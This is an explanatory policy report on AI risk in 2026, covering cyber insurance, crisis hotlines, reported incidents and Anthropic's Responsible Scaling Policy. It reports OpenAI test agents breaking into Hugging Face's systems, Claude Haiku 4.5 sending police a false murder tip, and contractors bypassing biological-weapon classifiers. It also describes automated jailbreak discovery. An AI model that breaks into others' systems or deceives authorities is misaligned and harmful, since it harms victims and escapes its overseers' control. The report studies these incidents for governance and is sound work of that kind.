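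Better sensing could make a country harder to invade but easier to bomb. It often favors the defender on land, because an attacking army has to leave cover and gather its forces, which gives a defender who sees this both a warning and a list of targets. But fixed sites such as air bases, radars and command posts can't be hidden, and the Chinese planning software ranked targets of this kind.

How a force adopts the tools may matter more than either effect. An army that uses Maven to cut its targeting staff from 2,000 to 20 gains speed but loses most of the people who might notice a mistake. Keeping more of them would make targeting slower but probably more accurate. Crews need to learn when to distrust the system and, as the *Vincennes* case shows, when to believe it. Adoption can also change quickly. The Pentagon went from using Claude in classified systems to banning it within months.

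For this reason, attackers are less likely to have a structural advantage here than in software, where, in the simple model used earlier, they gain whenever repairs lag behind discovery. The Iran war is the largest public example of AI speeding up an attack, and it fits the view that AI helps the attacker. But the United States and Israel already had much stronger air forces, and nobody has published an estimate of how many targets they would have hit without AI.

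## Insurance against AI-enabled cyberattacks

Most large companies in North America and Europe already buy cyber insurance, so this market is a good test of the agenda's question about pricing risk. Prices kept falling after Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI-enabled cyberattacks were coming. If markets can prepare a society for predictable threats, insurance should have become more expensive, or at least stricter.

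The market is also small. Companies paid about $15.3 billion for cyber insurance in 2024, and this insurance covers roughly 1 percent of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (2026), a study by Currat, Perry and Yong for the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors.

### How insurers price a policy

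To price a policy, an insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its likely size. For a firm with a 1 percent chance each year of losing $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The insurer then adds its running costs, a margin in case its estimate is wrong, and a return for the investors whose capital would pay the claims in a bad year. Competition determines how much of this total it can charge.

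Fire and car insurers can base their estimates on decades of claims, but cyber insurers have far less data because many victims don't disclose attacks. Old claims also become less useful for predicting losses as attackers change their methods. Cyber insurers therefore rely heavily on simulated disasters, mostly from three companies whose models can give different estimates for the same set of policies. Currat and colleagues found it unclear whether the lack of data makes cyber insurance too cheap or too expensive.

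Insurers therefore pay close attention to a customer's defenses. Some application forms have more than fifty questions about things such as backups and how quickly the firm installs patches, and some insurers scan a customer's systems for flaws. According to TechTarget's *6 things to check in your cyber insurance policy fine print*, insurers sometimes require customers to install patches within a set period, and can reject a claim if they don't. Insurers deny 40 to 44 percent of cyber claims, often because the firm had described its defenses wrongly or let them lapse, according to Help Net Security's *Reading between the lines of a cyber insurance policy* (2026).

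A patching deadline in an insurance policy gives a firm a strong reason to act, but 30 days is too long when an AI model can write an exploit in hours. A much shorter deadline would exclude power companies and others with hard-to-patch systems from coverage.

### Has insurance improved security?

There is some evidence that insurance has improved customers' security, but most of it comes from the industry. In the main markets, the number of claims per policy has been stable or falling in some segments, which Currat and colleagues attribute mainly to better defenses among insured firms. This doesn't show that insurance caused the improvement, because ransomware frightened uninsured firms too, and insurers prefer customers who are already careful. Currat and colleagues also cite a report by the Geneva Association, an insurers' research group, that points to studies finding a positive effect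 on customers' security.

The *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of American insurance regulators, found that average ransom payments among a large broker's clients fell by 77 percent in 2024, which it credits to better security controls and negotiation. But clients of the broker Aon reported 22 percent more incidents. Insurance may limit the damage from attacks better than it prevents them.

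The incentive also has limits. In interviews with Currat and colleagues, people in the industry said that insurers demand a minimum standard but customers gain little by exceeding it. Some firms may take less care because the insurer will pay, a problem known as moral hazard. Only 10 to 20 percent of small and medium-sized firms in North America and Europe buy cyber insurance, compared with 60 to 70 percent of large ones.

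Higher premiums also do little for open-source software, because they can push a bank to install a patch but don't pay the volunteer who has to write it.

### When one flaw hits every customer

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million. It should expect 100 claims a year, or $100 million in losses. If the attacks are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much losses vary from year to year, is about $10 million. Now suppose that all the firms use the same program, and the only risk is a 1 percent chance each year that attackers exploit a flaw in it at every firm at once. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion.

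The table shows how this affects the price if the insurer wants to be 99.5 percent sure it can pay every claim and investors want an 8 percent annual return on the capital they put at risk.

| | Independent attacks | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | About $10 million | About $1 billion |
| Money needed to pay claims | About $127 million | $10 billion |
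| Cost of capital per firm | About $200 | About $79,200 |
| Premium per firm, before other costs | About $10,200 | About $89,200 |

Few firms would pay $89,200 to insure against a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million. Signing up more customers doesn't help. Insuring four times as many firms makes independent losses more predictable relative to the premiums, but it also quadruples the loss from a shared flaw.

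Real insurers face a mixture of the two. Three companies provide more than 60 percent of the world's cloud infrastructure, so a failure at one of them could cause thousands of claims. The NotPetya malware of 2017 cost the drug company Merck alone about $1.4 billion by its own estimate. About 85 percent of the insured losses from NotPetya came through property policies that didn't mention cyberattacks, so those insurers had never priced the risk. IAIS's *Global Insurance Market Report (GIMAR)* (July 2026) warned that AI and geopolitical tensions could produce correlated losses across cyber, property and liability insurance.

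Insurers pass much of the risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. Between 2022 and 2024, reinsurers received roughly 50 to 75 percent of cyber premiums. But the five largest accounted for 62 percent of the cyber reinsurance business in 2025, so the same few companies would bear much of the loss from a shared flaw.

### A year is a long time

Cyber insurance policies typically run for a year, and AI can change a lot in that time. A policy that began the day before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview had more than seven months left when Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3.

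Something similar happened with ransomware in 2019. American insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, rose by an average of 30 percentage points that year, according to *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) by the risk-modeling company CyberCube. The industry grasped the full extent only when companies published their annual results in early 2020. Weiss's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry’s Glass Jaw?* puts annual insured losses at $500 million in 2019 and $4 billion to $6 billion in 2025.

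After the Mythos announcement, CyberCube estimated from its model a 25 percent chance that the loss ratio would exceed insurers' plans by 10 points, and a low single-digit percent chance of another 30-point rise. The second estimate looks low for a market that had a rise that large so recently, and CyberCube says falling prices could make these outcomes more likely.

Currat and colleagues suggest that insurers may need to assess customers continuously instead of once a year. Continuous assessment would help even if the premium stayed fixed, because an insurer that finds an unpatched server can tell the customer right away.

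### Prices after Mythos Preview

In April 2026, the chief executive of the insurer Arch warned that Mythos could make future losses faster, larger and more systemic (Intelligent Insurer, *Anthropic’s Mythos a ‘real, current threat’ to the cyber market*, 2026). By October, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, was saying that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold. But Sellers found that insurers' prices did not yet reflect such warnings (*Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, 2026).

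The insurance broker Marsh's price index shows the same thing. Cyber insurance prices worldwide fell 7 percent in the second quarter of 2025 (TechTarget's *What CIOs need to know about cyber risk insurance issues*), 5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the twelfth quarterly fall in a row (*Ceny ubezpieczeń na świecie spadły o 6% w drugim kwartale 2026 roku*, 2026), and 4 percent in the third (ECO's *Preços dos seguros comerciais no mundo caem 5% no terceiro trimestre*, 2026). The decline is slowing, but it had already slowed to 5 percent in the first quarter of 2026, before Anthropic announced the model.

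Insurers have plenty of capital and are competing hard for customers, and most have stayed profitable. In *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, S&P Global Ratings expects that modest price increases will keep the business profitable. It also describes a less likely but plausible outcome in which insurers charge too little for another year or two, lose money, and then raise prices sharply and reduce coverage.

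Falling prices would be justified if AI helped defenders more than attackers, a possibility Currat and colleagues leave open. Average prices also don't show the discounts for careful firms and surcharges for careless ones. But insurers overall did not raise prices ahead of a threat their own executives were describing. In 2020 and 2021, they raised prices only after the ransomware claims had come in.

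### What policies leave out

Insurers have done more to limit what they cover. Since March 31, 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks. The wording of such exclusions matters. In 2023, an American appeals court ruled that the war exclusion in Merck's property policies did not apply to the NotPetya cyberattack.

The newer exclusions may also be hard to enforce. An insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, which is difficult when a lone hacker's attack can look like a state's. A company could therefore wait years to learn whether its policy covers an attack.

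Exclusions for AI itself mostly affect kinds of insurance other than cyber insurance. In January 2026, the organization that drafts standard American policy wording introduced optional exclusions for injuries and property damage caused by generative AI, and the insurer Berkley filed a much broader exclusion. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a RAND study which found that most insurers neither explicitly cover nor explicitly exclude AI losses. RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the standard exclusions.

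Cyber insurers have tended to do the opposite. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), leading insurers now state that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure. But the limits can be low, and a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some insurers also exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers at once.

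Specialist companies such as Armilla and AIUC, along with the reinsurer Munich Re, sell cover for AI systems. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* lists underperforming models, false outputs and copyright infringement among the risks these policies cover. The policies help a company when its own AI makes a mistake, but do little when a criminal uses someone else's model to attack the company.

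### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond moves part of an extreme risk from insurers to investors. The investors put up money in advance and earn interest on it. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. Because the money is already set aside, the insurer doesn't depend on a reinsurer that could fail in the same disaster.

Insurers have made little use of these bonds for cyber risk. Only one new cyber bond had closed in 2026 by mid-July, a $35 million deal called Cumulus Re that protects the reinsurer Hannover Re against major cloud outages. It would take about 285 bonds of that size to cover the $10 billion loss in the example. Cyber bonds made up 1.3 percent of the outstanding market, and AXIS and Swiss Re had not renewed theirs. S&P Global Ratings attributes this mainly to cheap reinsurance rather than a lack of willing investors. If so, the bonds will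 become more common only once reinsurance gets expensive, which may be after the first big loss.

### Who would pay for a catastrophe?

The victim of an AI-enabled attack and its insurer usually bear the cost, while the developer of the model pays nothing. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes to change this through strict liability for some AI harms, under which a company must pay even if it was not negligent, and compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. A developer that had to insure against such claims would face a higher premium before releasing a dangerous model, which is close to what the agenda calls for.

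The difficulty with cyberattacks is proving which model the attacker used. An American law would also be far easier to enforce against Anthropic than against a foreign developer whose model weights anyone can download. Insurers can learn little from past lawsuits about what premium to charge, because 150 of the 249 generative AI cases RAND examined were about intellectual property or training data.

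Governments already share the cost of terrorism with insurers, and some of these programs cover cyberattacks. Britain's Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018, but it doesn't cover lost data or interrupted business when there is no physical damage. The American program pays only if the government certifies an attack as terrorism, so a ransom attack by a criminal gang would probably not qualify. Currat and colleagues warn that public support could encourage both insurers and their customers to take less care. They recommend that insurers keep part of the risk and that only firms with strong security qualify. If governments protected AI developers in the same way, the developers would keep the profits from a risky release while taxpayers bore the worst losses.

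Nuclear insurance in the United States is a precedent for a pooled fund. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, they all contribute up to a legal limit. The few companies that build the most capable AI models could do the same, which would give each a reason to care about the others' precautions. But a nuclear accident happens at a known plant, whereas a cyberattacker may use several AI models, including some from developers outside the fund.

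Some losses would be too large for any of these arrangements to cover without government backing. Lloyd's has estimated that a major attack on financial payment systems could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion, more than 200 times annual cyber insurance premiums. Compensation also cannot undo deaths from an engineered pandemic, so preventing one has to rely mainly on measures other than insurance.

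The Institute appears to have published nothing on insurance as of early December 2026. It could help insurers most by easing their shortage of data. Anthropic can see how often people try to use Claude for attacks and which industries they target, but it rarely learns what an attack cost. Insurers have that figure for the attacks they pay for, but they seldom know whether the attacker used AI. Combining Anthropic's data with insurers' claims data, with customers' names removed, would give insurers a better basis for pricing coverage for AI-enabled attacks.

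## Warning others in an AI crisis: hotlines and the incidents of 2026

A prompt warning can limit the damage from an attack while it is still going on. The agenda's question about *crisis planning* starts from the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Three events in the summer of 2026 show how warnings about AI are passed on in practice. In two of them, an AI model interfered with someone else's systems, and most of the delay in warning others came before the model's developer had noticed a problem.

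### How the 1963 hotline worked

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline because their messages had been dangerously slow during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Americans took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offering a settlement. A second, tougher message arrived before they had drafted a reply. The two governments signed an agreement in Geneva on June 20, 1963, and the line opened on August 30.

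The hotline was a teleprinter line, not the red telephone on the president's desk shown in films, and its American end was in the Pentagon. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and the other side translated. Writing is slower than speech, but it leaves a record and gives leaders time to think. The operators encrypted each message with a random key tape that they used only once, so a message that decoded properly almost certainly came from the other government. They tested the line every hour.

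The American and Soviet governments first made serious use of the hotline during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. The two governments used the line again during the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

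The hotline worked because each government knew who was at the other end and that this person controlled the missiles. Each could also trust that a message was genuine, and both feared starting a nuclear war by mistake.

### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without an export license, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic switched off both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate.

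The government was reacting to a warning that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It attributed the discovery to a "trusted partner", which CNN identified as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Amazon also sells access to Claude. Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood the flaw, and its executives flew to Washington to explain. Tom Brown, a co-founder, reportedly took over the negotiations from Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

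In late June, the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The dispute had lasted 18 days. Neither side explained what technical changes, if any, had settled it.

A hotline would have helped little here, because the company and the government had no trouble reaching each other, but they lacked an agreed way to check a reported flaw before acting on it. A joint test with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testers, over that first weekend might have shown whether the flaw justified such a broad order. Since the details remain secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government overreacted or Anthropic played down a real danger.

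### Who told Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police

Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI detected the activity on July 19, told Hugging Face on July 20 and announced it on July 21.

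Hugging Face had already disclosed an attack that it believed an AI system had carried out from start to finish. According to Головне в Україні's *ШІ-агент OpenAI вийшов з-під контролю та здійснив кібератаку на Hugging Face*, co-founder Clément Delangue said the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a leading AI laboratory, though it didn't know which one.

Hugging Face still lacked a full account of the attack after learning the attacker's identity. On July 25, Delangue demanded that OpenAI hand over complete records so that independent researchers could investigate (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, 37 days after it first notified Hugging Face.

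The Philadelphia case did much less damage but took far longer to come out. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the city's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). It also briefed the White House and notified the other government agencies affected by similar incidents, according to Anderson's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

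| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and the Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Incident began | July 11 | July 18 |
| Developer noticed | July 19 | September 28 |
| Developer told those affected | July 20 | October 7 |
| Developer told the public | July 21 | October 9 |
| Days until the developer noticed | 8 | 72 |
| Further days until it told those affected | 1 | 9 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The full delay was 81 days, closer to three months than two.

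In both cases, detection took eight ninths of the total time. If each company had called as soon as it noticed, Hugging Face would have known one day earlier and the police nine days earlier. In 1962, sending and decoding the message was the slow part, which a better line could fix, but OpenAI and Anthropic mainly needed to watch their own models more closely.

Anthropic's nine-day delay in telling the police is still hard to justify. The company may have wanted to finish reviewing similar cases first, but it could have made a short call before then. If the tip had been believable enough to get past the spam filter, detectives could have spent those days looking for someone who didn't exist.

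A hotline that Hugging Face could use itself might have helped it more. If every leading laboratory had run a contact point for victims, staffed around the clock, Hugging Face could have sent each laboratory the times and technical traces of the break-in and asked whether the agent was theirs. OpenAI could then have searched its records for a specific event, and might have found it sooner.

### Reporting laws and the White House accord

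A 2025 California law requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, sets a limit of 72 hours. Such deadlines would have made little difference in Philadelphia. California's law mostly covers incidents that cause death or show a risk of catastrophe, and a false tip does neither. The deadline also runs from discovery, so the 72 days in which Anthropic noticed nothing wouldn't count, and the report would go to the state instead of the police.

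After the Hugging Face break-in, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory incident reporting. The security executive Katie Moussouris said laboratories and regulators needed ways to inform victims promptly. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) had already proposed that governments make developers disclose incidents on an ongoing basis.

A company with no legal duty to disclose has reasons to wait. OpenAI's disclosure led to a lawsuit from a nonprofit AI safety group, which the company says has no merit. Lawyers who expect such suits may advise their clients to say as little as possible until an investigation is over, but the victim needs the information at the start.

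On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee these measures. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. None of the four measures requires a company to warn outsiders harmed by its model.

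Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). In WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing".

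The accord could still speed up warnings indirectly, because better monitoring helps companies notice problems sooner. The signatories have since agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). At the same meeting, on December 3, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A joint message like this can prevent panic, provided the companies would also be willing to say publicly that a threat was real.

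AI companies also have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, security flaws and worrying abilities in their models. But a hospital or police department harmed by a model is not a member. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a threat fusion center for AI as the solution. Fusion centers combine information held by different organizations, which would help with an attack that each of them can see only in part.

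### What companies may say to each other

Antitrust law complicates any link between AI companies. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to slow development could be one.

On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He asked the government to mediate talks between the laboratories, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued all four companies, arguing that their leaders had made an illegal agreement that would leave subscribers with worse products.

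The plaintiffs object to competitors who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit over ‘illegal agreement’*. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their evidence comes from the companies' public statements, and that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

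A simple warning carries little legal risk. OpenAI's warning to Hugging Face about the break-in didn't fix a price or limit what either company could sell. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

The legal risk grows when companies discuss what to do next. Suppose Anthropic tells Google that a training method has produced a dangerous model, and both stop using the method. They have probably done nothing wrong if each decided alone, but if they promised each other to stop, a plaintiff could call that an illegal agreement. Yet a joint pause may be the only kind that neither company fears will lose it money. Amodei's waiver would therefore matter more for the response to a crisis than for the first warning.

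A waiver also has to be narrow. Companies allowed to discuss how fast to release models could use the same meetings to protect their profits or hold back a smaller rival. Having a government official present would make that harder, which is a good reason to prefer the mediated talks that Amodei asked for first.

### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders discussed an emergency line for AI as early as 2023, when they met near San Francisco. The first formal talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated the American fear of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. In November 2024,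 the two countries still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they agreed to set up regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which describe the channel in almost the same words, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

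Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the talks should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that his speech did not make clear whether the channel was already working. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. When Trump and Xi met again on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

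The governments also have to decide what counts as a serious incident. A break-in at a power company is an easy case. At the Institute's launch, Anthropic raised a much harder one by asking who in the world "should be made aware" if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Such an event might have no victim and break no law, and the country where it happened would have strong military and commercial reasons to keep quiet.

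### Britain's Manchester Compact

On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. It would keep humans in control of AI, require developers to disclose risks and report incidents, let independent experts check their work, and make sure the public benefits. Burnham wants the G20 to agree to it at a summit in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

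The compact would include countries that the US-China channel leaves out, and it would make developers, who usually know first, responsible for reporting. But the summit is a year away, and GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in less than half that time. Burnham himself acknowledged that the world can't wait a year, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

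### Where the hotline analogy breaks down

A hotline helps only if a government knows whom to call. In 1963, only two governments could start the war that both feared, but an AI attack may come from anyone. Shortly before Burnham announced his plan, a cyberattack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham told members of parliament that the speed and nature of the activity pointed to AI tools, but investigators had not established who was responsible.

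Private companies also control most of the systems involved. Unlike a Soviet leader, who could order his own missile crews to stand down, an American official who gets an alert from Beijing about a model must first find out which company runs it. A government channel therefore needs staff who can reach the right engineers at any hour, and even those engineers can't help if someone else is running a copy of an open-weight model.

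Speed is another difference. OpenAI's agents had finished their work at Hugging Face six days before OpenAI noticed. Officials who took even a day to approve the wording of a message would be too late to stop a break-in like that one, but they could still help the victim find out what the agents had taken.

The best reply to these objections is that a channel can be useful even if it doesn't stop an attack. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* stopped nothing, but Moscow learned from it what the American aircraft were doing. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese state bank instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials might have concluded that the American government was attacking them, and they might have hit back. A prompt message explaining that a company's test had gone wrong, with technical details the bank could check, would have given them a reason to wait. In Payne's simulated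 nuclear crises, only the side that had an accident knew it was one. A channel can help the other side find out.

China might still doubt the message, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Encryption can prove who sent a message, but not that it is true. Logs and other evidence would help, as would a record of honest reports about smaller incidents.

Installing a hotline does not by itself give two governments a record of talking to each other. The United States and China agreed on a military hotline in 2007, yet in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. India and Pakistan have had a line since 1971, but their military leaders have seldom used it, even when tensions rose. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington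 and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. They could start by reporting minor incidents to each other, about as serious as the false tip in Philadelphia, so that the officials handling a dangerous one have already dealt with each other.

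## Anthropic's safety policy and its June 2026 proposals to governments

The Institute can study a threat even if Anthropic has not promised to act on the results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Frontier Safety Roadmap and June 2026 framework for governments address some of the six questions, but none of them covers surveillance.

### What the Responsible Scaling Policy covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, is voluntary and deals only with catastrophic risks. It sets four thresholds at which an AI developer needs stronger safeguards. Two are the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic applied to Mythos 5. The third is for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The fourth is for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large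 teams of top researchers.

Anthropic has rewritten the research threshold twice since April. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of AI progress, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. For example, if computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year to meet the second condition.

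The policy sets no threshold for hacking, so it didn't require Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic could also release a model much better at hacking without crossing any of the policy's four thresholds.

Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. The report must describe the threats Anthropic considered, the evidence about what its models can do, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If part of its justification is that competitors are just as dangerous, it must compare its models with theirs and describe what it has done to get better regulation.

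The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it when the argument about competitors plays a major role. An outside review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the research threshold and the report's public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need.

One of these reports has already corrected an earlier one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had not considered the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. It raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that for about two weeks gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic deserves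 credit for publishing the correction, but its staff had overlooked a large gap in the company's safeguards.

### From a promise to pause to a plan

Anthropic's safety policy was stricter as written before Version 3 took effect on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 replaced that commitment with plans Anthropic expects to carry out on its own and recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

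Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought Anthropic would pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

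Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the research threshold:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

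The case most like 2026 falls between these two. If a competitor's model were as close behind and as weakly safeguarded as GLM-5.3, the policy would require no delay. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments."

Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It has since moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The company can therefore slow down without a rule, but outsiders can't rely on such a delay because management is free to shorten it.

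### Two goals on the Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress. It says the goals are not hard commitments but admits, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company.

One of Anthropic's goals was to get better at breaking its own biological safeguards. It already paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers its safeguards should block. In February it gave itself until January 1, 2027 to develop an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all of those outsiders combined.

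It finished in October. Anthropic compared an automated system with the human submissions it had received between April 20 and September 11, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one to two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks to months.

This is useful for *faster defense*, because a company that finds a weakness in two days can start repairing it sooner. But the comparison measured how well the system finds jailbreaks and gave no figures for how many Anthropic then fixed. An attacker who built a similar system would save just as much time. The result is Anthropic's own assessment, and the company had not yet published the detailed account it promised.

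Anthropic's goal for data retention was to complete an internal report by April 1 on retention rules, including the zero-retention agreements that hamper investigations, and then, within six weeks, either set a new goal or announce that it would not set one. It finished the report on March 29 and decided on May 5 not to set a new goal. Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that the company had already begun a major project on retention and didn't need another deadline to keep it moving.

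The project led to the 30-day retention rule, which Anthropic introduced a month later for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Dropping the goal therefore did not end the work, but it left the public without a date or a standard for the rest of it. The report is internal, so people outside Anthropic can't tell whether its findings called for a rule that also covered the older models.

### Duties for developers in the June framework

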